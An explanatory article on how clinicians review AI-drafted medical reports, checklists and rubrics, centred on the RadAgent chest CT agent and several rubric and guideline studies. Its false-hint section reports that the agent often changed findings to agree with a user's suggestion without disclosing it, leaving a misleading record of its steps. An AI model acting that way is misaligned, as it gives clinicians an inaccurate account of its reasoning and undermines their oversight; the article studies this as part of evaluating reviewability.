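# Clinician Review of AI-Drafted Checklists, Protocols and Reports

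## What AI drafts in medicine and where a clinician checks it

In clinician review of AI-drafted material, a doctor, nurse or other health professional reads text that an AI system has written and approves, changes or rejects it before anyone uses it. The text may concern one patient, such as a radiology report or a reply to a patient's question, or it may be a checklist or protocol that staff and software will apply to thousands. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 77% used generative AI (software that produces new text or images), up from 32% a year earlier. About 73% used it for ambient documentation (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note), 42% for messages to patients and 34% for discharge summaries. A hospital counts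 as a user whether a few of its doctors use a drafting tool or all of them do, so these figures don't show what share of documents AI drafts.

The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. The figures for individual tasks are lower. The breakdown in Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* gives 30% for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, and 19% for draft replies to patients.

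### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage with plausible words, one fragment at a time. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, to produce assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen et al., 2025) points out that what a model learned in training stays fixed afterwards and is a poor source of current facts. The model by itself also retains nothing from one request to the next. Anything it should take into account about a patient therefore has to be in the prompt, the text that the surrounding software sends it. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can draft a report from the scan itself.

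AI drafts read fluently whether or not they are right. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of ambient documentation in one clinic, describes a note in which the drug pantoprazole had become *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", an error any reader would notice. The clinic also caught a less obvious error in a cardiologist's draft. After the patient had talked about their cancer history, the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which looks like ordinary clinical prose.

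Bluethgen and colleagues define an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to external tools and some freedom to decide which to use, when and how. A tool is any other program, such as a search engine, a dose calculator or a model that outlines organs on a scan. In a tool call, the language model writes the tool's name and inputs, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. For a spot in the lung, an agent might call detection software, receive a diameter in millimetres, and then fetch last year's scan to check whether the spot has grown. The loop ends when the agent marks the task complete, a serious error stops it, or it uses up its budget. In a workflow, programmers set the order of the steps in advance and the model only fills in each one.

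In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) trained a chest CT agent this way, using a score based on both the quality of its reports and the coherence of its tool calls.

In medicine, AI agents are still largely limited to research. Bluethgen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents had not yet entered radiology practice. Hospitals mostly use simpler systems, in which a model produces a draft from one or a few requests.

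### From a CT scan to a signed report

A computed tomography (CT) scanner measures X-rays from many angles, and a computer turns the measurements into a stack of cross-sectional images, often several hundred for a chest. The images go to the hospital's picture archive, where a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting them, opens the stack and scrolls through it slice by slice. When a chest CT shows several nodules (small round spots, most of them harmless but a few early cancers), the radiologist, according to Bluethgen and colleagues, catalogues the characteristics of each nodule, compares them with earlier scans, weighs the patient's history and the possible diagnoses, and arrives at a recommendation.

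The radiologist then dictates a report. It conventionally includes the reason for the examination, the technique, the earlier scans used for comparison, the findings organ by organ, and the impression, a short conclusion that the referring doctor reads first and sometimes reads nothing else. Much of the findings section records what is absent. "No pleural effusion" means that the radiologist looked for fluid around the lungs and saw none. If the report didn't mention effusion, the referring doctor couldn't tell whether the radiologist had looked for it.

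A checklist helps guard against skipped steps. A chest CT shows the lungs, airways, heart, large vessels, bones and part of the upper abdomen, and a radiologist who has found the mass that explains a patient's cough may pass too quickly over the spine. A checklist that names every place to look makes the omission visible, but it does not supply the skill to interpret what is there. *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI-written clinical notes, cites the long record of checklists being useful in high-stakes fields. Surgery and aviation are familiar examples.

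AI can enter this process before or after the radiologist looks at the images. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, a company statement of November 2026, describes both. In the company's commercial software, the radiologist dictates findings in any order, and the program sorts them into sections and drafts the impression. Separately, under a research protocol, vision-language models draft findings directly from the images, on average for more than 37,000 examinations a day. A radiologist who has dictated the findings has already formed a view of the scan and checks the draft against it, whereas one reviewing findings drafted from the images may read the model's findings before forming a view.

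Regulators have moved more slowly on tools that draft reports from images. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reported in June that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised none of these tools, though practices were already using them in studies with ethics-board approval. A breakthrough designation gives a developer closer contact with the agency and sometimes a faster review, but not permission to sell. The drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) was also unauthorised in late November, when the company described it as investigational. In the European Union, a2z Radiology AI announced that month that its CT software, which supports report drafting on scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, had been certified as a medical device.

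Radiology comes up often in this subject partly because its material became digital early. It accounted for 76.5% of the 1,430 AI device authorisations on the FDA's list up to December 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). This figure does not show how much the devices are used, and most of them detect or measure something rather than draft text.

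### Reusable material and case-level drafts

A case-level draft is a report, note or message that a model writes about one patient, such as a visit note from an ambient documentation tool or a reply to a patient's message. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a Dutch academic hospital, describes one way to draft these replies. One model classified each incoming message as general, results, medications or paperwork. The record system then combined the message, the instructions for that category and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies and current medicines, and a second model drafted the reply.

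Reusable material is a checklist, protocol, decision rule or scoring rubric that somebody writes once and that people or software then apply to many patients. One example is an order set, a ready-made group of orders for a given situation, such as the hours after a knee replacement. Vanderbilt University Medical Center maintains 1,496 order sets, and *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* uses language models because checking so many by hand against current evidence takes a lot of staff time. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a test of medical language models, a model proposed wording for the criteria in the scoring rubrics, and specialist physicians adopted 80.7% of the proposals.

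A document's form does not determine which group it belongs to. *From Feedback to Checklists* notes that most work on AI-written checklists produces a new list for each text, whereas it aims to write one that applies across patient encounters. The two groups are also not independent. In the Dutch hospital, the AI drafted every reply using one of four sets of instructions written in advance, so a mistake in the instructions for medication questions could have affected every reply about medication.

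That is the main reason to consider reports and checklists separately. A wrong sentence in a drafted report affects one patient, and the radiologist can check it against that patient's scan. A wrong item in a checklist recurs in every case until somebody notices, and its reviewer can check it only against general knowledge of what such patients need. However, a hospital can spend days reviewing one checklist, which it cannot do for each of 37,000 drafted reports.

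### Three points at which a clinician can check

A clinician's first chance to review is before deployment, when they can correct the checklist, order set or instructions that the system will follow. It makes sense to review reusable material at this stage because one correction applies to all later cases. This review cannot catch errors that arise in a particular case, such as a misheard drug name.

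Next, a clinician can read each output before it takes effect. The chief executive of one radiology drafting company told Palmer that radiologists then check and edit statements instead of dictating a full report. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used before sending them. The frequent edits show that clinicians were reading the drafts, but not whether they found the errors, because many edits concern tone or length.

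Auditors check a sample of finished documents to learn how often errors get through. Samples tend to be small. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI tool and evaluated 356 of the drafts (4.7%) for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias. Who checks the notes matters as much as how many they check. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes, and a doctor who overlooked an omission when filing a note may well overlook it again. An audit comes too late to prevent the first harm from an error, but it can reveal a pattern that no single draft would show, prompting people to correct the reusable material.

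Signing is one of several activities that are called human oversight but are not review. A signature makes the clinician responsible for a document but does not prove that the clinician read it closely. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* separates signing from review in its model case of a referral letter, where the physician reads the draft, corrects it, adds the precise question for the specialist, and only then signs. Under time pressure, clinicians can keep signing drafts after they have stopped reading them closely. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output or the absence of an alert instead of checking for oneself, makes this more likely.

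The supervisor of a running system watches how the software behaves over many cases, for instance through logs of errors and edits, and can restrict it or switch it off. The supervisor does not have to read any particular draft before it reaches a patient.

Researchers can test a system without a patient waiting for care, by running it on past or invented cases with known answers and counting how often it agrees. Most evidence on medical agents comes from such tests. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies and found mainly public benchmarks, simulations, historical data and small expert evaluations. A good test result gives little indication of whether a busy doctor would notice the remaining errors. Developers' own checks also fall short of clinical review. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), two AI coding assistants turned clinical guidelines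 into executable rules, which the researchers compared with the originals. The paper states that this comparison was not independent clinical validation.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the F1 score

Tests of this kind use a few standard measures. Suppose a model drafts reports on 100 chest CTs, 20 of which show a lung nodule.

| | Draft reports a nodule | Draft reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
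| Nodule present | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No nodule | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The drafts report 16 of the 20 real nodules, a sensitivity of 80%. They report no nodule on 72 of the 80 nodule-free scans, a specificity of 90%. For comparison, *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* reports that five radiologists who read chest X-rays without AI had sensitivities for abnormalities ranging from 54.2% to 80.7% and specificities from 84.9% to 93.4%.

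Specificity matters more for a drafted report than for software that looks for a single disease, because a report covers many possible findings. If a draft covered 100 findings with a specificity of 99% for each, a scan with none of them would yield one false finding on average, which the radiologist would have to find and delete.

The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of reported nodules that are real. Precision here is 16 of 24, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either is low:

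F1 = 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The formula leaves out the 72 scans correctly read as negative. This is useful for rare findings, where a model could reach 100% specificity by never reporting anything.

When there are several findings, researchers have to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose two of the same 100 patients also have a rare abnormality, and the drafts miss both cases with no false alarms. The F1 score for that finding is 0. Macro-F1, the plain average over findings, falls to 0.36 because it weights rare and common findings equally. Micro-F1 pools the counts for all findings before computing the score, so it mostly reflects common findings and falls only to 0.70.

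Researchers can also measure the sensitivity and specificity of the clinician who checks the draft. Sensitivity is the share of errors the clinician finds and corrects, and specificity is the share of correct statements they leave alone. To calculate either figure, researchers need to know beforehand which statements are wrong, and nobody knows this in everyday practice.

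## A chest CT checklist drafted by a model and corrected by a radiologist

RadAgent, the chest CT agent that Roschewitz and colleagues presented in April 2026, follows a checklist of this reusable kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, wrote the first version. A radiologist reviewed and corrected it, and the corrected text then formed part of the agent's instructions for every scan. The list is short on purpose, so that the agent keeps some freedom in choosing its steps. In paraphrase, its nine items tell the agent to check:

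1. the airways, including the position and width of the windpipe and any bronchi that are thickened, abnormally widened (bronchiectasis) or plugged with mucus;
2. the lung tissue, for nodules, masses and diffuse patterns such as ground-glass opacity (a hazy whitening) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or cells);
3. the pleura, the lining around the lungs, for fluid, thickening and escaped air (pneumothorax);
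4. the heart, with its chambers, its coronary arteries and the pericardium, the sac around it;
5. the aorta, the pulmonary arteries and the mediastinum, the space between the lungs that holds lymph nodes, thymus, oesophagus and thyroid;
6. the diaphragm and the upper abdominal organs;
7. the spine, ribs, breastbone and collarbones, for fractures, lesions, worn joints and a narrowed spinal canal;
8. the chest wall, breasts and armpits, for masses, swelling, uneven muscles and air under the skin;
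9. devices such as catheters, pacemakers and surgical clips, with their position and any complications.

The coverage of RadAgent's checklist is conventional. In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote thousands of chest CT reports under nine headings of their own, which collaborating radiologists reviewed. RadAgent's checklist includes every chest region in those headings. The two lists largely match, though the *NV-Reason-CT* list gives the oesophagus and the great vessels separate headings and leaves the abdominal organs to a second list.

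### How the agent uses the checklist

RadAgent is built around Qwen3-14B, a language model that takes only text as input, so it gets all its information about the scan from ten tools. Two use CT-Chat, a vision-language model for chest CT, one to draft a complete report and the other to answer questions about the whole scan. A classifier estimates the probability of each of 18 abnormalities, and Google's Gemma 3 answers questions about individual slices. Two tools outline organs or fluid collections, three select slices, and one adjusts the display range to bring out lung, bone or soft tissue.

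A run starts with CT-Chat's draft report. The agent then goes through the checklist, with instructions to mention every item in the final report and to use other tools to check each abnormality in the draft. At every turn it lists its findings so far. If two tools disagree, it is supposed to call more and go with the majority, to keep the list consistent. The final report summarises only the last version of this list, so a finding that the agent drops along the way is left out unless the agent adds it back.

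Roschewitz and colleagues give an example in which the draft mentioned slight emphysema (damaged, over-inflated air spaces) and tiny nodules in both lungs. The classifier put the probability of a nodule at 43% and returned a negative result. The agent then queried CT-Chat about one region after another, from the lungs to the chest wall. CT-Chat reported medical devices but no major abnormality. The final report kept the emphysema and the nodules and added a sentence on devices.

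The agent's instructions are to vary its tools because each makes different mistakes. After training, it mostly used the report generator, the classifier and repeated questions to CT-Chat. These tools are closely related. Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, trained an image model called CT-CLIP to match scans with their reports, then built CT-Chat by connecting CT-CLIP's image-reading part to a language model. RadAgent's classifier is a fine-tuned CT-CLIP. When CT-Chat confirms a finding in a draft that it generated itself, the second answer adds little independent evidence, and a majority among such tools may only repeat a shared mistake.

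### Results against CT-Chat

The study compares RadAgent with CT-Chat working alone. Most of the scans come from CT-RATE, a public collection of 25,692 chest CTs from one centre, each with its radiologist's report. Another 3,632 come from Duke University's RadChestCT collection.

To score a report, the researchers use a text classifier to record which of 18 common abnormalities the report describes, then compare the result with the labels for the radiologist's original report. Hamamci and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 reports that they had labelled by hand. Because the original report is the reference, an abnormality that the agent correctly reports but the radiologist left out counts as an error.

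| Measure | CT-Chat | RadAgent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 16.4% | 22.2% | 5.8 |
| Micro-F1 | 27.4% | 32.5% | 5.1 |
| Robustness to wrong hints | 58.9% | 83.7% | 24.7 |
| Faithfulness | 0% | 37.0% | 37.0 |

The F1 scores in the table are calculated from the published gains. Macro-F1 rose 5.8 points, a relative improvement of 35.4%, so CT-Chat must have started at 5.8 / 0.354 = 16.4%. The same calculation for micro-F1, with a relative gain of 18.6%, gives 27.4%. Roschewitz and colleagues' project page lists slightly larger gains, 6.0 and 5.4 points, which imply nearly the same starting scores.

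Both systems score low. An agent with 22% sensitivity and 22% precision for every abnormality would have a macro-F1 of 22%. It would miss almost four in five of the abnormalities present, and almost four in five of those it reported would be false. The relative gain of 35.4% sounds large mainly because the baseline is small.

Newer models do much better on CT-RATE. Myronenko and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 59.2% for the reports their model writes. They warn that published results on this dataset differ in how researchers select scans and extract labels. The difference between the two figures is therefore not an exact measure of improvement, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to method alone.

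They also re-tested the fine-tuned CT-CLIP that serves as RadAgent's classifier. With a cut-off of 50%, its macro-F1 was 26.6%, compared with 39.8% for CT-CLIP without fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned version ranked scans slightly better, with an AUROC (the chance that a scan with an abnormality receives a higher score than a scan without it) of 0.76 against 0.73. Its macro-F1 was probably lower because many of its scores for real abnormalities fall just short of the cut-off. The 43% for a nodule in the example run may be such a case, though only the original report could show whether it is. Hamamci and colleagues themselves judged CT-CLIP's detection too weak for clinical use, even after fine-tuning.

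The choice of F1 also affects what the study can show about a checklist. Roschewitz and colleagues rejected an alternative, GREEN, which uses a language model to count the findings that two reports share. In their example, a patient had a large amount of fluid around both lungs. A long report that listed many normal structures but said there was no fluid scored 0.88, while a short report that described the fluid correctly scored 0.22. F1 avoids this problem because it ignores normal findings, and the researchers argue that readers generally assume an unmentioned abnormality is absent.

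That argument is reasonable for comparing models, but referring doctors also rely on the normal findings. RadAgent's instructions require it to mention every checklist item, but F1 doesn't measure whether it does.

### False hints

The lower half of the table comes from a test of how easily a user can mislead each system. Roschewitz and colleagues picked an abnormality at random from the original report and added a right or wrong hint about it to the prompt, beginning with "I think that". The hint resembles a suspicion that a doctor might type in before asking for a report.

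Robustness measures how well correct answers survive a wrong hint:

robustness = (cases right without a hint and still right after a wrong one) / (cases right without a hint)

RadAgent gave up about one in six of its correct answers, and CT-Chat about two in five. Each system started with a different set of correct answers, so the percentages don't cover exactly the same cases, but the gap of almost 25 points is substantial and is the study's clearest result in RadAgent's favour. It probably helps that RadAgent queries its tools repeatedly, which gives it evidence from the scan to weigh against the hint.

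Faithfulness measures how often the system openly acknowledged a hint, for instance by writing "as you suggested", when that hint, right or wrong, had changed its answer to match. RadAgent did so in 37.0% of these cases. In the other 63%, it changed a finding to agree with the user without saying so, and a clinician reading the record of its steps would think the agent had reached the finding on its own. CT-Chat never acknowledged a hint, but it produces only a finished report, where an acknowledgment would be unusual.

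Another language model, Qwen3-235B, decided whether each output acknowledged the hint. To check its labels, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini relabel 161 of the RadAgent cases, including 61 that Qwen had marked as acknowledging the hint. The two models agreed on 91%. Because the labels are imperfect, Roschewitz and colleagues treat 37.0% as an upper bound on the true figure.

This convention is cautious, but it does not follow from the error rate, because wrong labels can raise or lower an estimate. The researchers sampled up to 100 cases for each label, so the 61 were presumably all there were, which puts the total at about 165 (61 / 165 = 37.0%). Agreement of 91% leaves 14 or 15 disputed labels. If Qwen had wrongly labelled all of them as containing an acknowledgement, the true share would be roughly 28%. If it had missed an acknowledgement in all of them, the share would be roughly 46%.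 In either case, a reviewer could not count on the agent to disclose that it had followed a suggestion.

An acknowledged hint also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the record is accurate. Myronenko and colleagues' model also writes out its reasoning. They treat this text as an explanation for clinicians to check against the scan and don't assume that it shows how the model reached its answer.

### What the study shows about the review

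None of these results isolates the radiologist's contribution. Roschewitz and colleagues used the same checklist throughout and did not run the agent with Gemini's uncorrected draft or without a checklist. Unlike CT-Chat, RadAgent has a second language model, eight further tools, a round of reinforcement learning and the checklist, and any of these could account for the gains. The researchers did compare CT-Chat with the agent before training, and they tried several training rewards, but these comparisons concern training.

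The paper describes the review in one sentence. The researchers do not report what the radiologist changed, how long the work took or whether the radiologist consulted a guideline, and they name no second reviewer. They print the final checklist but not Gemini's draft. The word "corrected" implies at least one change, which could have been anything from adding a missing organ to moving a comma. Without the draft, nobody outside the team can count its errors or work out what share of them the radiologist found.

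A direct test would compare the agent's reports when it is given the corrected list, the uncorrected draft and no list. The agent was trained with one particular list, so a fair test would retrain it for each condition. Training took 150 steps on eight processors, so two more runs are feasible for a laboratory of this kind. It would also help if radiologists marked the errors in the draft beforehand. Otherwise, finding no difference could mean that the draft was already good, that the reviewer missed its errors or that the score did not capture what the corrections changed.

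Roschewitz and colleagues published the full checklist, which many papers do not include, so anyone can compare it with the scans and the scoring method. The observations below come from that comparison, not from the paper. Nothing in the published results indicates that any of these oddities harmed the agent's performance.

### The checklist item by item

Some errors are only in the wording. The item on bones lists the sternum (breastbone) twice in a row, and the item on the abdomen misspells "diaphragm". A language model will understand both items anyway. The errors might come from Gemini, the radiologist or whoever prepared the figure, so they are little evidence about the radiologist's medical judgement, but they suggest that nobody proofread the final text closely.

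The item on the pleura includes the "enhancement pattern" of any thickening, meaning how strongly the tissue brightens after an injection of contrast dye. Both datasets consist of scans without contrast, so the agent could not report this for any patient in the study. The item on blood vessels avoids this problem because its check for whether the pulmonary arteries are open has the condition "if contrast-enhanced". The checklist may have been meant for wider use, since the researchers describe it as something that users can adapt, but then the pleural item needed the same condition.

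The 18 scored abnormalities are spread very unevenly over the nine items:

| Checklist item | Scored abnormalities |
|---|---|
| Airways | Bronchiectasis, peribronchial thickening |
| Lung tissue | Nodule, opacity, consolidation, emphysema, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), fibrotic scarring, mosaic attenuation, interlobular septal thickening |
| Pleura | Pleural effusion |
| Heart | Enlarged heart, pericardial effusion, coronary artery calcification |
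| Vessels and mediastinum | Arterial wall calcification, enlarged lymph nodes |
| Diaphragm and upper abdomen | Hiatal hernia |
| Bones | None |
| Chest wall, breasts and armpits | None of its own |
| Devices | Medical material |

Lung tissue accounts for eight of the 18 CT-RATE labels, so this one item determines almost half of the macro-F1 score. The labels cover the heart fairly well, enough for *Cardiac-CLIP* (2025), a model for cardiac CT, to use a selection of them as a test of heart findings. The only label for the upper abdomen is hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach slides up into the chest. An agent would lose no points for missing a liver tumour, a broken rib, a breast mass or a pneumothorax, which can be an emergency.

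If Gemini's draft had omitted the bones and the radiologist had added them, the correction would barely change this score. The training also used a second measure, in which a language model compared all the abnormal findings in two reports, so a correctly reported fracture could earn credit. The headline accuracy figures do not include this second measure.

Conversely, emphysema, atelectasis and mosaic attenuation (a patchwork of lighter and darker lung) count towards the score, but the lung item names none of them, so the agent has to infer them from "focal abnormalities" and "etc". The checklist mentions emphysema only as subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin and a different condition. A radiologist would look for emphysema in the lungs without being told. Whether a language model does so depends on its training and on whether the first draft happens to mention it, as it did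 in the example run.

### Two reports on medical devices

The checklist includes a question about devices "like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, surgical clips etc.", their position and any complications. In that run, the agent turned the question into a statement in the final report: "Devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present." A referring doctor can't tell from this which device the patient has or where it is, and might even conclude that the patient has all five kinds.

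The classifier's output also gave reason for doubt. Its 18 categories include medical devices, and it had returned low probabilities for every category that the printed example leaves out, including devices. The instructions call for further checks when tools disagree, but the abridged record shows no attempt to resolve this disagreement.

The scoring method is unlikely to penalise such a sentence. *HyperCT* (2026), another chest CT project that sorts reports into the same 18 categories, defines medical material as any foreign medical object or device, such as a catheter or stent. A report that "devices" are present meets that definition as fully as one that locates a catheter tip. Finer scoring is possible, since *Machine-Learning-Based Multiple Abnormality Prediction with Large-Scale Chest Computed Tomography Volumes* (2020), the paper behind RadChestCT, has separate labels for pacemakers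 or defibrillators, chest tubes, tracheal tubes and clips. Its model recognised pacemakers and defibrillators very well (AUROC 0.98) and clips much less reliably (0.78).

In a second published run, the same checklist item led to a far more specific report. CT-Chat returned a request for the scan instead of answering the question about devices. The agent then extracted five evenly spaced slices and passed them to Gemma 3 with the question. Gemma 3's answer listed several central venous catheters, a surgical clip in the right chest wall and a possible pacemaker lead, all of which went into the final report. Roschewitz and colleagues present the run as an example of recovery from an error, and changing tools was sensible.

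The answer is harder to trust. According to Gemma, the clip was visible on the third, fourth and fifth slices, which the file names show were numbers 149, 198 and 248 of a stack of about 300. In a scan of the whole chest, the third and fifth slices would be roughly 10 cm apart. A surgical clip is usually no more than about a centimetre long, so one clip cannot appear on all three. There may have been several clips, a different object or nothing at all, and the published record does not include the original report, which would settle the question. A radiologist could check in seconds by scrolling through the scan, but the final report is worded confidently, with no sign that a check is needed.

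The failed question to CT-Chat repeated the checklist item almost word for word. It asked at once whether any of five kinds of device were present, where they were and whether they had caused complications. A radiologist correcting the checklist for a colleague to follow would have no reason to object to that wording, because the colleague would split it into separate checks. But RadAgent can also use the same words as the prompt for a tool that returns one short answer. To correct the item for that use, the radiologist would have to test it on the tools as well as read it.

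## Reviewing a checklist or protocol that will be used on many patients

A clinician reviewing a drafted checklist can approve, reword, delete or add items, or reject the whole draft. The RadAgent team did not record which of these its reviewers did, but several other teams have, mostly for scoring rubrics, which are lists of criteria that people or software use to grade an AI system's answers. Rubrics differ from clinical protocols, but a mistake in either is repeated with every use.

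### What reviewers do to a draft

For *JHealthBench-L*, specialists chose between a plain Japanese translation of each English criterion and a model's proposed improvement. They adopted the proposal for 80.7% of the criteria, chose the plain translation for 14.5% and wrote 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians then reviewed the result independently, and at least one of them flagged 6.4% of the criteria. Most flags concerned duplicates, combined requirements that needed splitting, medical accuracy, unclear wording or the number of points.

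The physicians flagged 5.0% of the adopted model proposals and 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites, but 14.1% of the criteria for which the specialists returned to the plain translation. Rejecting a draft is therefore not automatically safe, because its replacement also needs checking. However, the specialists may have returned to the translation mainly for criteria that were already difficult.

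*CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on AI support for decisions about hospital inpatients, recorded how two groups of clinicians edited drafted criteria:

| Action | Spine group | Obesity group |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 3.4% | 0% |
| Added | 2.7% | 0% |
| Marked as not relevant | 16.9% | 6.0% |

The paper attributes the difference to specialty habits, with the spine clinicians willing to rewrite the draft and the obesity clinicians treating it as a list to tick off. But the groups reviewed different cases, so the drafts may instead have suited the obesity cases better. Both groups removed far more than they added.

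Some review procedures leave little room to add criteria that the model failed to draft. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a test of how language models conduct medical consultations, three experts separately voted to keep or delete each criterion the model had drafted, and could comment on its wording. A criterion needed two votes to stay. The system then merged overlapping criteria and incorporated the comments.

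*Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes a Chinese medical language model, reports that when models wrote rubrics for training, the drafts were too alike from case to case and sometimes missed core points. Medical experts therefore first defined what a rubric should assess, such as diagnostic accuracy or communication. Models then drafted many candidate criteria, and the experts selected those that suited each case and gave each one a weight from −10 to 10. Models used this reviewed set as a pattern for a much larger one, so a mistake that the experts missed could spread well beyond the cases they had seen.

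The team later compared the output of its trained rubric generator with the experts' selections for 100 cases and reported 92.7% consistency. This figure does little to show whether the core points are now covered. GPT-4.1, another language model, made the comparison and counted two criteria as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension. Two criteria about diagnosis could therefore match even if only one named the symptom that mattered.

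### A cancer guideline turned into questions

The most detailed record for clinical material comes from Color Health, a US company. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes its software, which identifies the tests a newly diagnosed cancer patient still needs before treatment. A language model reads a published guideline and extracts the possible recommendations, questions about the patient, and a logical rule that links the answers to each recommendation. Experts review this logic. For each patient, a model then answers the questions from the medical record with "yes", "no" or "unknown" and cites the sentences it relied on. Ordinary software applies the rules to the answers, and a clinician can correct both the answers and the resulting list of tests.

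The questions and rules are reused across patients, while the answers are drafted for each case. The team tested the system on 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer, running each case once with the records up to diagnosis and once with the records up to treatment. A primary care physician employed by Color reviewed all 12,532 answers and changed 260 of them, or 2.1%. The team later attributed these changes to errors by the system (1.3% of all answers), the way the study had prepared the records, such as removing identifying details (0.7%), and the physician's own mistakes (0.1%).

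There were about 160 real errors. In 40.4% of them, the model drew a wrong inference, such as concluding that a woman was postmenopausal because she was over 50. Another 36.6% were errors with dates. The remaining 23.0%, about 37 corrections, came from ambiguous questions.

One of these questions was whether a patient's breast cancer was "advanced disease (stage III)". Under the model's interpretation, "yes" could also cover stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs, which did not fit how the rule used the answer. A doctor who knows the guideline understands what the question means, so a reviewer reading it on its own could easily approve it. The ambiguity becomes visible with a patient who has stage IV disease.

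Correcting the answer for that patient leaves the faulty question in use for the next one. Rewording the question fixes the problem for later patients, and the system makes this fairly easy. An expert edits only the affected rule, and the software saves the guideline as a new version. It also keeps the old versions, so a hospital could later work out which patients it had assessed with the faulty wording. RadAgent's question about medical devices needed a similar fix.

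### Why an edit rate is not an error rate

Al-Dajani and colleagues conclude from the small number of changes that their system is more than 95% accurate. That conclusion requires the physician to have found nearly all the errors. An edit rate combines several quantities:

edit rate = (share of items that are wrong × share of those that the reviewer changes) + (share of items that are right × share of those that the reviewer changes anyway)

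A low edit rate can mean a good draft or an inattentive reviewer. If 2% of items are wrong and the reviewer corrects all of them, the edit rate is 2%. If 10% are wrong and the reviewer corrects a fifth of them, the edit rate is also 2%, but 8% of the items go into use with an error.

The physician also reviewed the list of recommended tests and changed 135 of 2,971 entries (4.5%). The team judged most of these changes to be valid corrections, which made up 4.2% of all entries. For the true error rate to stay below 5%, the physician must have found at least 84% of the errors (4.2 / 5.0). The study didn't measure how many errors the physician missed, but the pace of the review gives some reason to doubt that the physician found that many. The system asked roughly 36 questions for each colon cancer patient, and the physician spent a median of 2.3 minutes reviewing the answers. For each breast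 cancer patient, it was roughly 89 questions and 5.2 minutes. That left about four seconds per answer, which is enough to read it but rarely enough to check it against the record.

Edits can also overstate the number of faults in a draft. In 39.2% of the valid corrections to the list of tests, the physician had used clinical judgement to depart from the guideline. In one case, the system recommended a PET-CT scan because the patient's kidney failure and enlarged heart looked like signs that the cancer had reached other organs. The physician removed the scan because neither condition was due to the cancer. The team counts such changes as system errors but expects them to continue however good the software becomes, because doctors don't follow guidelines as strictly as the system does.

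Heavy editing is also hard to interpret. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted each case with two possible recommendations. It also labelled whether each recommendation promoted, violated or was neutral towards each of four values: the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and fairness. The drafts had already passed several automated checks, including one for clinical plausibility.

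Physicians had time to review 110 of the 287 drafts that passed. They rejected 60, often because the choice depended on medical evidence rather than values or because the dilemma seemed contrived. They edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept, changing a median of 42% of the words in the edited texts, and revised the value labels in 18. At most 26 of the 110 drafts were therefore accepted unchanged.

The rejections are good evidence that the automated checks were too lenient, but it is less clear how many of the edits corrected an error. When eight physicians later labelled the values from scratch, pairs of them agreed on 59% of the labels on average. Most disagreements were about whether a value was involved at all. With agreement this low, a reviewer who changes a label may be correcting a mistake or only replacing the model's judgement with their own. The new labels also changed the top-ranked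 value for six of the 12 language models that the team assessed.

To calculate an error rate from an edit rate, researchers need to know how many errors the reviewer missed. They can estimate this by planting known errors in the draft or by comparing what independent reviewers find.

### Clinician-written and model-written rubrics

A hospital might ask whether it needs clinicians at all if they change so little in some drafts. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written by clinicians with rubrics written by a model for 823 encounters, most of them real. The rubrics were used to grade notes from Hyperscribe, a documentation tool made by Canvas Medical, which funded the study and employs several of the researchers. Each rubric covered one encounter, but software applied it to 70 notes, ten from each of seven versions of the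 tool.

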